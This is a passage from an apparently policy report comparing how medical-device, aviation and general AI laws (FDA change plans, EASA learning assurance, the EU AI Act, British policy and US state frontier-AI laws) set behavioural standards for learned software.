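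FDA guidance is not legally binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's standard warning that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". An authorised plan is binding, so a maker that departs from it significantly without a new submission is selling a device that the FDA has not authorised.

#### A scan reader retrained on new hospitals' data

Suppose a company sells a program that finds 90 per cent of the cancers in breast scans. It trained the program on scans from five hospitals, and ten more hospitals have offered theirs. The company's plan might contain the following.

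- **Changes.** The company will retrain the existing network on scans from the new hospitals. The type of scan, the patients and the program's use will stay the same.
- **Tests.** It will run each new version on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. They include 400 cancers, 100 of them in women with dense breast tissue.
- **Limits.** A new version must find at least as many cancers as the current one and raise no more false alarms. Among the 100 cancers in dense tissue, it may find at most three fewer.
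- **Effects.** The new hospitals may have younger patients or different scanners, so the company explains what harm this could do and which test would reveal it.

The company retrains the program and gets these results. The numbers are invented.

| | Cancers in the test | Current version finds | Retrained version finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense breast tissue | 100 | 84 | 78 |
| Other breast tissue | 300 | 276 | 290 |
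| All | 400 | 360 | 368 |

The retrained version finds eight more cancers overall but six fewer in dense tissue, so the company is not allowed to release it. The company can add scans of dense tissue to the training data and try again, or send the FDA a new submission arguing that the overall gain outweighs the loss in dense tissue.

The difference of six cancers might be due to chance. Suppose the two versions disagree about 20 of the 100 cancers, with the current version right about 13 and the new one right about seven. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time. The limit may therefore block a harmless update, but requiring statistical proof of harm before blocking one would let more bad versions through. A larger test would reduce both kinds of error, but the company would have to find more women with cancer and dense tissue.

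If a later version passes, the company can release it, update the label and tell the hospitals what has changed. The plan does not allow the company to have the program read MRI scans, or dismiss scans without a radiologist seeing them, because those changes would alter what the device is for.

Such a plan is in effect a behavioural standard for one product, which the maker drafts and the regulator accepts. The company and the FDA settle the limits before the product is sold, when the company most needs the FDA's agreement, and the FDA doesn't have to set one limit for all software that reads scans. The weakness is that the FDA doesn't have to see each new version before release, so it relies on the company to run the tests honestly and not to keep retraining until a poor version passes by luck. Competing products may also have different limits, and a hospital choosing between them will usually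 see only a summary of each plan.

### Guidance on monitoring, and looser rules for advice

A program can get worse without any update when the hospital using it changes. A new scanner may produce sharper pictures than those in the training data, or a new clinic may bring in older patients. Engineers call this data drift. In January 2025 the FDA published a 67-page draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It covers monitoring after release as well as design and testing.

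The draft was still not final in April 2026, when Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, said the centre planned to finish it, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA put the final version on its "B-list", for guidance it will publish if resources allow. Tarver also said that makers must train AI on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate it in those patients.

The FDA moved faster to loosen its rules. On 6 January 2026 it replaced its 2022 guidance on software that advises doctors. Under the old guidance, a program that gave one recommendation rather than several generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such a program if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions for exemption, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support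 (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions that Congress had not written into the law.

The critics had a reasonable legal point, and a doctor gains little from a list padded with bad options. But a single recommendation gives the doctor nothing to compare it with, so the doctor is more likely to approve it automatically. The change also depends on someone deciding that only one recommendation is appropriate, and in practice the maker will usually decide this.

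On the same day, the FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products. A wristband that estimates blood pressure or blood sugar without piercing the skin can now avoid device rules if its maker promotes it only for general wellbeing, not for diagnosing or managing disease. Six months earlier, the agency had sent a warning letter to Whoop, a maker of fitness bands, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. The measurement can be equally wrong however the product is marketed, and a user with untreated high blood pressure may still draw a medical conclusion from a reassuring number.

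Hospitals have had trouble with software whose advice no regulator had reviewed. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, sold a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals used it without FDA clearance. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The program missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Epic disputed their method. Few hospitals have the staff to run a similar test, but the FDA could have asked for one before the program went on sale.

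### Britain: a sandbox and a commission

In 2023, Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published five principles for change control plans jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, plans should be focused on specific changes, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed with the product's whole life in mind. British law does not yet have a full equivalent of the American procedure.

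Since 2024 the MHRA has run the AI Airlock, a sandbox in which companies and officials examine real products together. Vallance had suggested medical AI as a subject for such a scheme. The first group of products included a service that monitors programs hospitals already use for drift, and tools built on language models, which can produce false statements. The Airlock helps officials work out what evidence a rule should require, but it does not approve products.

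Britain strengthened monitoring before it settled the rules for approval. Regulations in force since June 2025 require device makers to collect data on how their products perform in use and to report serious incidents faster. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, under Alastair Denniston, to advise on a new framework during 2026. One question is how to classify software by risk. British rules still put some diagnostic and advisory programs in the lowest class, where the maker can declare compliance without an outside assessor, and the MHRA wants to move many of them into higher classes.

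### What happened after authorisation

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) examined 521 of them and found no published clinical validation for 226, or 43 per cent. Makers or researchers had tested the others on past records or by following new patients, but only 22 devices had been through a randomised trial. Makers may have given the FDA unpublished data on some of the 226, but doctors can't use that data when deciding whether to trust a device.

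Lee and colleagues (2025) counted recalls among 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of the devices, about 6 per cent, had 182 recalls between them, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation.

Six per cent is not alarming by itself, because a recall can mean a quick software fix, as with Waymo and the pickup truck, and some of these devices are whole scanners that a maker may recall for reasons unrelated to AI. Many had also been on sale for only a short time. The early timing of the recalls is more worrying, because it suggests that better testing before sale would have found some of the faults. The link between recalls and missing validation fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since devices without clinical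 studies may differ in other ways.

Recalls also miss a common kind of failure, in which the program works as designed but doesn't help. The best-documented example is software that marks suspicious areas on breast scans. The FDA approved the first such program in 1998, through the demanding premarket approval route, and American clinics came to use these programs on most scans. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 scans read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3 per cent of cancers with the software and 87.3 per cent without it. By then it had been on sale for 17 years, and Americans were paying more than $400 million a year for it.

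Newer programs do much better. In a Swedish trial, Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 80,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. Radiologists detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other, and did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group. The software in both studies could pass a test on stored scans, but only the studies of radiologists using it showed which kind helped.

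### How rigour rises with severity in aviation

Under DO-178C, the severity of a failure sets the development assurance level of the software involved. The table shows the levels for a large passenger aircraft and the number of objectives developers must meet at each.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 71 |
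| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | B | 69 |
| Major: possible injuries, or much more work for the crew | C | 62 |
| Minor: slight inconvenience | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | E | 0 |

Level C has only slightly fewer objectives than level A, but it requires less independent checking. Someone other than the developer must verify 30 objectives at level A and five at level C. The whole system depends on the initial classification, which is why the 737 MAX was certified.

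The required level also depends on the type of aircraft. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains that software whose failure would be catastrophic must meet level A in a large passenger aircraft but may need only level C in many small ones. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, considers even this approach too coarse for drones and other lower-risk aircraft, and is drafting a less demanding software standard for them.

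#### Why a trained network doesn't fit

A developer under DO-178C starts with requirements and breaks them down until each is small enough to program. For example, one might say that a horn must sound if the aircraft is below 200 feet with its wheels up. A reviewer can trace that requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and can trace any line back to the requirement it serves. The developer has to remove or justify code that serves no requirement, because it may do something nobody asked for.

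Suppose an aircraft's software finds the runway in pictures from a camera in the nose. The requirement is clear, but the software meets it with a network of ten million trained numbers, none of which corresponds to a runway's edge or its painted markings. A reviewer can trace the short program that multiplies the numbers back to the requirement, but not the numbers themselves. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard, describes the detailed design as developed by the machine and "not directly traceable to functional needs". SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* analyses at greater length why existing standards can't be relied on for AI.

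The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has developed a replacement called *learning assurance*. In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data. For the runway finder, the developer would define the runways, weather, times of day and other conditions in which it must work. The developer would then show that the pictures cover those conditions and that people labelled them correctly. After training, the developer would test the network on pictures not used in training, then install it on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because adapting a network to run on a smaller computer can change its outputs.

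The hardest step is showing that good results on test pictures will carry over to real flights. For independent pictures drawn from the same conditions as those flights, a standard result in statistics gives the number needed:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is how far the true error rate may exceed the measured one, and δ is the accepted chance that the gap is larger. With δ at 5 per cent, the developer needs about 15,000 pictures if ε is one percentage point and 1.5 million if it is a tenth of a point. Frames from one video of one landing don't count as separate pictures, because they all show the same runway in the same light.

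Even an excellent network for detecting runways in camera images makes too many mistakes to rely on alone. If it processes ten images a second and gets one in a thousand wrong, it makes 36 errors an hour. A filter can discard an error that makes the runway appear to jump sideways for a tenth of a second, but low sun may spoil every image for ten seconds. The aircraft therefore needs another source of information, such as satellite navigation, to show when the network's output is wrong. EASA calls this safety risk mitigation, and accepts that developers may need it because they can't always examine the workings of the "black box" well enough.

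### Europe's proposed rules

EASA also classifies AI by how much authority it has, on a scale from 0 to 3 that it sets out in a paper for aviation directors in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026).

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information without a direct link to decisions | Sorting old maintenance records |
| 1 | Helps a person, who decides and acts | Suggesting a radio frequency to a pilot |
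| 2 | Decides or acts under a person's oversight | Flying a diversion that the pilot can override |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention | Flying a cargo drone that somebody monitors remotely |

An AI system's authority is separate from the severity of the harm it could cause. Wrong advice on where to land could kill everyone on an airliner even if the pilot makes the decision, while a fully automated drone over the open sea may endanger nobody. The developer therefore has to satisfy requirements for both authority and severity.

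In the concept paper, EASA said it would at first accept networks trained on labelled examples no higher than level C, and networks that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level D. Engineers can normally build part of a critical system to a lower level if another part backs it up, but EASA ruled this out for AI components.

These limits apply to the assurance level, not directly to the number of people at risk. In many small aircraft, software whose failure would be catastrophic needs only level C, so a network could in principle perform a function whose failure could kill the four people in a light aircraft. On an airliner, the same rule would bar it from any function whose failure could kill even a few passengers.

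In November 2025 EASA began turning the concept into law with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and would apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. Organisations would have to assess risks before seeking approval, show that their data represent real operations, and set measurable indicators for monitoring the system in service. A network could not keep learning in flight. Its developer would retrain it on the ground and release each new version through a documented change process, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports.

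The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that black-box systems are unsuitable for cockpits, air traffic control and maintenance. It has a strong case on level 2, where a pilot is supposed to watch a machine that is nearly always right, and EASA itself warns that simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. The association's demand for software that people can fully understand goes much further, because it would rule out almost every neural network, including one that only suggests a radio frequency. The association also has an interest in how many pilots an aircraft needs, though that doesn't make its argument about oversight wrong.

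EASA's rules were still not close to final in late 2026. Comments on the proposal closed in March, and the agency had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to fields such as aircraft design and airports. In June, EASA also published a new draft of its concept paper, which added level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The agency took comments on the draft until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

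Companies are mostly proposing assistants. One of the ten finalists in an AI competition at EASA's conference in September helps crews compare options in an unusual situation. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot still decides, Ryan reports. Another finalist helps engineers with certification paperwork. EASA thinks such a tool may not need its own qualification if someone independently checks all its output. By the same reasoning, an AI program that writes ordinary flight software could be easier to accept than a small network inside the aircraft, because reviewers can trace the code it writes.

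### The joint standard that industry is writing

EASA's proposal sets out what developers must achieve, and they will need an agreed way to show that they have achieved it. Since 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a document that describes one. It is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, and it covers aircraft and air traffic control.

The August 2025 draft of the standard's first edition covered only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. It left out cybersecurity and human factors, on which separate groups are now preparing reports. Developers would still assess the hazards of the whole system in the usual way, then set performance requirements for the learned part. SAE International and EUROCAE call this a "performance-based approach", in which a network would have to meet error thresholds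 and be developed through a sound process. The draft thus combines a management standard with behavioural limits that each developer derives for its own system.

The standard is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and expected to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report gave a later date, the third quarter of 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a meeting planned for 7 December. A follow-up on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

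People from Airbus and Thales chair the European group, and EASA's proposal refers to the group's draft standard. Industry is therefore helping to write the method that authorities may use to judge its products, as with the UN rules on automated driving, although staff from authorities also take part. A start-up building something unusual may find that the standard fits its rivals' methods better than its own.

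### The American roadmap

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its first AI roadmap in 2024, four years after EASA's, according to AIN's *FAA Publishes First Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The 31-page plan imposes no requirements. According to Airways' summary, the FAA wants to work within its existing safety system where possible, start with low-risk uses and learn from experience. The roadmap distinguishes *learned* from *learning* AI, just as the National Engineering Policy Centre distinguished locked systems from those that keep learning. Like EASA, the FAA treats AI as a tool that cannot be held accountable.

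The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, the page of its chief adviser on machine learning, states that the safety of machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Until the FAA has a replacement, each applicant has to work out an approach with the agency. Unmanned Airspace reported that the roadmap promised a policy statement asking applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and that the FAA said it would be directly involved in AI projects because they are novel. Direct involvement is sensible after the 737 MAX, where the FAA left most of the checking to Boeing, but the agency will need enough specialists for it.

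Research on the roadmap's central question is also unfinished. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work from 2021 to 2024, describes great potential for AI in uses such as collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify those uses with confidence.

### Why medicine went first

Medical regulators allow learned software onto the market widely and rely heavily on monitoring it in use, much as Walport suggested when he compared such software with drugs. Aviation authorities want assurance before the software enters service. Several differences between the industries explain this, and institutional caution is probably the least important.

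Software that finds 90 per cent of cancers in scans may be worth having, because radiologists also miss cancers and many hospitals have too few radiologists. Missing 10 per cent of cancers is an error rate that is easy to measure. Airliners are already so safe that a new component has to fail extremely rarely to avoid making them less safe, and no practical test can confirm that it meets the one-in-a-billion limit for a catastrophic failure. A doctor usually has time to disagree with the software, while a pilot may have only seconds. A single misreading harms one patient, but a flaw in the software can repeat the mistake in thousands.

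The law widens the gap between device and aircraft regulation. Under the 510(k) route, the FDA compares a new device with an old one, and Congress has told the agency to ask for no more evidence than it needs. Aviation authorities apply targets that don't depend on how well the previous product performed.

Monitoring also works better in aviation, which relies on it less than medicine does. After an aircraft crashes, investigators recover the recorders and publish the cause. But if a program misses a tumour, the patient may learn of the cancer two years later, and nobody may connect it with the software. The FDA receives reports of deaths and injuries from device makers and hospitals, but Babic and colleagues (2025), who examined the reports on about 950 AI devices, concluded that the system was insufficient for judging their safety. Medicine's approach saves time before sale, but patients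 are harmed when a weak product stays in use because no one notices. The 17 years of breast-scan software are the clearest example.

The harm from aviation's approach is harder to see, because it consists of accidents that a new system might have prevented. The United States has about 200 fatal accidents a year in private and other small-scale flying. If a learned cockpit aid could prevent 5 per cent of them, each year of delay would mean ten more fatal accidents. That percentage is a guess, and pilots who trusted the aid too much might cause other accidents. But regulators who ignore the harm from delay will usually delay longer, and the case for speed is strongest for small aircraft, which crash far more often than airliners.

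Regulators in each industry could adopt something from the other without changing their basic approach. The FDA could require stronger clinical evidence for software whose wrong answers would do more harm, even where a similar product is already on sale. Aviation authorities could agree limits for retraining in advance, as the FDA does. They already plan to require that networks learn on the ground and change only between versions, so a change control plan would be compatible with their rules if an independent party ran the tests at the higher assurance levels.

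## Do general AI laws set standards for how software behaves?

The rules for cars, medical devices and aircraft each cover one kind of product, but several governments have also made laws or policies for AI in general. These mostly regulate what companies do and leave others to decide how well the software must perform. None of them states, for example, how many tumours scan-reading software may miss or how soon a robot taxi must brake.

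| Law or policy | Required of the software | Required of the company | Who decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Risk management, testing, records and monitoring | The maker, guided by European standards |
| British AI principles | Nothing binding | Nothing beyond existing law | Each industry's regulator |
| California, New York and Illinois laws on the most powerful models | Nothing | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents | The company |

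### How software becomes "high-risk" in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as ranking job applicants or deciding which emergency calls are most urgent. Others are high-risk because they are a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law governing that product requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that reads medical scans needs such an assessment under EU law, so it is high-risk.

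In July 2026 the EU rewrote the definition of a safety component because the old one risked covering software that posed little danger. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component qualifies if its intended purpose, which the maker determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A program that stops lift doors from closing on somebody therefore qualifies. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency, such as a program that predicts which floor a lift should wait at, does not qualify on this ground.

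The EU definition covers a component if its purpose is safety or if its failure endangers people, whatever its maker intended. A test of purpose alone might have missed MCAS, which Boeing added to change how the 737 MAX handled. Authorities will have to insist on the failure test, because a maker that wants to avoid the high-risk rules will prefer to argue about purpose.

### "Appropriate" accuracy

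A high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain that level throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. Before sale, the maker must define measures and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them.

These requirements concern behaviour, but the maker sets the threshold. Suppose a company decides that its scan reader must find 85 per cent of cancers, and the reader finds 87 per cent in tests. The company has met its own threshold, but the Act contains no figure for judging whether 85 per cent was high enough. An outside assessor can object that rival products find 90 per cent, but has to establish separately for each product that the threshold is too low.

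The rule on human oversight has the same gap. The Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on them too much, overrule them and stop them. It does not require evidence that overseers catch mistakes. A behavioural version of the rule could require it. For example, an examiner could give radiologists 200 scans, plant a wrong AI reading in 20 of them and require the radiologists to catch at least 15. Such a test would show whether they had begun to approve the AI's readings automatically.

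### Why the detail is in standards, and why it is late

The EU has written much of its product law this way since the 1980s. Legislators set general requirements, and engineers on standards committees work out the tests and figures. No single error rate would suit toys, lifts and software that reads scans, and legislators would struggle to amend a long list of figures whenever the technology improved.

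The European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for the AI Act. Their committees draft the text, national standards bodies vote on it, and the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows a cited standard, an authority that doubts the company complies with the Act has to show why it does not. Some product laws also let a maker that follows harmonised standards assess its own product without an outside body, and the Digital Omnibus preserves this option for products that contain high-risk AI. A weak standard could therefore both lower the requirement and remove the outside check.

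The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and expected them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management in organisations that supply AI systems, and there was still no harmonised standard for accuracy, robustness or human oversight.

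The EU responded by postponing the rules for the listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus cites the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, companies will have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means.

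Some products will be exempt for longer. If a type of system is already on the market when its rules begin, the maker can keep selling it without meeting them, provided its design does not change significantly. This spares makers from recertifying old products, but it works badly for learned software. A company could keep selling a scan reader first sold in 2027 without ever improving it, while a competitor that redesigned its product to find more cancers would have to comply in full.

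The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act needed more than extra time, because its demands on high-risk systems are excessive and the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real". Companies cannot tell how demanding the accuracy and robustness requirements are until the standards exist, so this complaint and the opposite one, that the Act is too weak, are both partly guesses for now.

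### Private committees and public choices

Before the Act became law, critics objected to its reliance on standards. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in 2021 that standardisation was arguably where the real rule-making would happen. Many members of standards committees work for companies that can afford to send them to meetings for years, which patients' groups and charities seldom can. The public also often has to buy the finished standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to release several harmonised standards on toy safety to two campaign groups, because such standards form part of EU law and there was an overriding public interest in access to them.

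Defenders reply that standards bodies do not have final control. The Commission decides what to request, can refuse to cite a poor standard, and can write "common specifications" itself if the bodies fail to deliver. Companies can also comply with the law without following the standards. Most people who know how to measure the robustness of a neural network work in industry, so a committee without them would write worse tests.

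The reply is convincing about methods, because engineers are the right people to decide how many scans a test needs and how to keep test scans out of the training data. It is much less convincing about pass marks, because a mark of 85 per cent instead of 90 means that 50 more women in every thousand with cancer are told that their scan is clear. The freedom to comply in another way is also worth little to a small company that cannot afford to invent and defend its own method. A standards body could define the test and a public authority could set the pass mark, which would fit McLean's advice on acceptable risk.

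### Meeting the law on machines, devices and cars

The EU has connected the AI Act to its older product-safety laws in different ways.

| Product | How the AI Act's high-risk requirements reach it |
|---|---|
| Medical devices, lifts and toys | Directly, alongside the product's own law |
| Machinery | Through requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law by August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Through each industry's own rules, as the EU revises them |

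A company that makes AI software for reading medical scans must comply with both medical device law and the AI Act, although it can combine the paperwork for risk and quality management. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which AI Act requirements it can relax because product law already protects people at least as well. Outside assessors will need new skills, and the EU plans to record which products and which AI technologies each assessor is competent to judge. This is because an assessor that understands lifts may know little about neural networks.

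The AI Act grouped machinery with medical devices until July 2026, when the EU moved machinery out of that group to avoid overlapping rules. Machinery law will now set the AI requirements for factory robots, and those requirements must protect people to a level consistent with the AI Act.

The main rules for a robot taxi are still the EU's regulation on automated vehicles and the UN rules. The AI Act therefore adds least where existing rules already specify behaviour most precisely. If a vehicle must already avoid a pedestrian who crosses the road at 5 km/h, a further duty to be appropriately accurate adds little. But the Act's requirements on training data and record-keeping could fill gaps in vehicle law.

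### Britain: principles, and a bill that has not appeared

In 2023 the British government decided against a general AI law. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles covering safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge decisions. The principles do not bind companies. Each regulator interprets them using the powers it already has.

This works fairly well for software with a defined task. The medical devices regulator, for example, can ask how many cancers a program finds. A general-purpose model is harder to regulate this way, because it might write code for one customer and give medical advice to the next, and no existing regulator is responsible for the model itself. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 it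 had not introduced a bill to do so.

Ministers have sent mixed signals since. *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said in September 2026 that nobody should assume the existing framework would always be sufficient. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in the same month the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

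The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) then listed ten gaps, beginning with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. It has no guaranteed access to a model before release, and no power to act if it thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. The committee recommends, among other measures, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Because the duty would be general, courts or a regulator would still have to decide how much prevention is enough.

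On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on the most advanced models and said that independent testing before release should not be compulsory. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* that his main reason was that Britain might lose access to those models. Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if there were a new regulator.

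The danger is greater for AI models than for cars, because only a few companies build the most advanced models, whereas drivers can buy from a dozen other car makers if one leaves Britain. But the EU has had binding rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the main American developers still sell there, though the EU is a much bigger market to give up. The officials' fear also supports giving the institute legal powers, because a tester that can lose its access by displeasing the companies will find it hard to publish bad results.

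### American states: a company's own standard, with the law behind it

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company tests its models for severe dangers and what it will do about them. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Each company writes its own framework and must then follow it. It must also report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. From 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

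All three laws target disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause at least $1 billion in damage. Software that reads scans and misses one tumour at a time would never reach that threshold, however many patients died.

The laws enforce each company's own written framework, so what they require varies between companies. Suppose two developers test whether their models help untrained people to plan a dangerous experiment. The first company commits in its framework not to release a model that raises the testers' success rate by more than 10 percentage points. The second commits to apply "appropriate safeguards" if risks are significant. Both models raise the rate by 15 points, and both companies release them. The first company has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't, although its model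 is just as dangerous.

A company therefore has a reason to promise less than it did when its promises were voluntary. Many voluntary frameworks were already vague, and a legal duty to keep commitments gives companies' lawyers a new reason to leave them vague. Unlike the rule in the robot-taxi example, a law that holds each company only to its own commitments lets it set a lower standard than its rivals.

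The state laws are still stronger than self-regulation. A company covered by them can't decline to have a framework, as some signatories of the Seoul promises in effect did, or quietly abandon one when a launch is late. The state can also punish a company for misleading the public about its compliance. The laws go further than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which requires companies to write a plan but not to carry it out. They are weaker than the FDA's procedure for changes to medical software, in which the company also drafts the limits but the agency can refuse them. Giving a state official the power to reject an inadequate framework would bring the laws much closer to that procedure, provided the state could find people able to judge a framework.

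An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its framework can discover that it skipped a test, but has no basis for objecting that the test was too easy. The fines are also small for the companies covered. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, and its law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which is more than $1 million a day. Damage to a company's reputation could cost it much more, especially if large customers require legal compliance in their contracts.

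Even so, once several companies have published their thresholds and test methods, a regulator can compare them and require every company to match the better ones. The state laws may prove most useful as a first step towards such requirements.

Congress could prevent the states from reaching a second stage. In June 2026 a leading AI developer proposed that Congress write the three state laws into federal law and then bar states from adding their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". Developers would have one set of rules instead of several, but if the federal version also let companies write their own standard, no state could demand a stricter one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that federal law should displace state rules only on the safety functions it covers, and that developers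 should have to engage independent evaluators as well as publish their frameworks.

### The proposals of late 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for much more on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can help build its successors, and control over the overall pace of development. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that competition pushes companies towards carelessness, and that only a legal requirement can make all of them comply.

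Outside testing would remedy the main weakness of the state laws, because somebody other than the developer would see the results first-hand. It would need protection from the developer's influence, because companies that choose and pay their evaluators will tend to pick lenient ones. An earlier plan from Anthropic (2026), which proposed obligations on developers that included external evaluation, tried to prevent this. The Decoder reported that evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and that a rating and assignment system would stop developers from seeking out a lenient one.

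The waiting period, like the height limit on small drones, reduces the harm a mistake can do but does not set a standard for how the software behaves. A power to block a release comes closer, since officials would need to say what test result justifies a block. Officials deciding whether to block training would have to rely on tests of smaller models and on the company's precautions, because the model would not yet exist. Unless the law states the grounds for refusal, companies could not know in advance what would be acceptable, and officials could be too harsh or too easily persuaded.

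#### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". Economists use the term for regulation that comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, often by keeping out competitors. Sacks argues that an audit costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a billion, so only large developers can afford one. He thinks the problem would be worst for the many small, customised models that businesses are now building.

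Fixed compliance costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If evaluators and audits cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, they would take 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $100 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. The usual answer is to exempt small companies. New York does this with a revenue threshold, and Anthropic's June plan would have applied only to models trained with a large amount of computing power.

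An exemption weakens Sacks's objection now but may not for long. Anthropic expects that building a dangerous model will take less computing power over time, so it eventually wants to base the threshold on what a model can do. Such rules will cover smaller companies as the technology gets cheaper. If lawmakers exempt those companies anyway, they leave out models that may be just as dangerous and that anyone can download and modify. Lawmakers would avoid this choice if taxpayers paid for testing small developers' models.

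Amodei also has an obvious interest. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. His interest is a good reason for legislators to write the details themselves, but a poor reason to reject outside testing, which would give Anthropic less control over how the public judges its models.

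Product liability works better where binding standards exist. New European rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, strengthen liability and treat software as a product. A court can presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm. It can also presume a defect if the maker refuses to hand over relevant evidence, which removes one of the main obstacles for victims. Liability and binding standards are therefore less like alternatives than Sacks suggests. He would rather let product liability discipline developers than create an approval regime, as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

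### Can a model with no fixed use have a standard?

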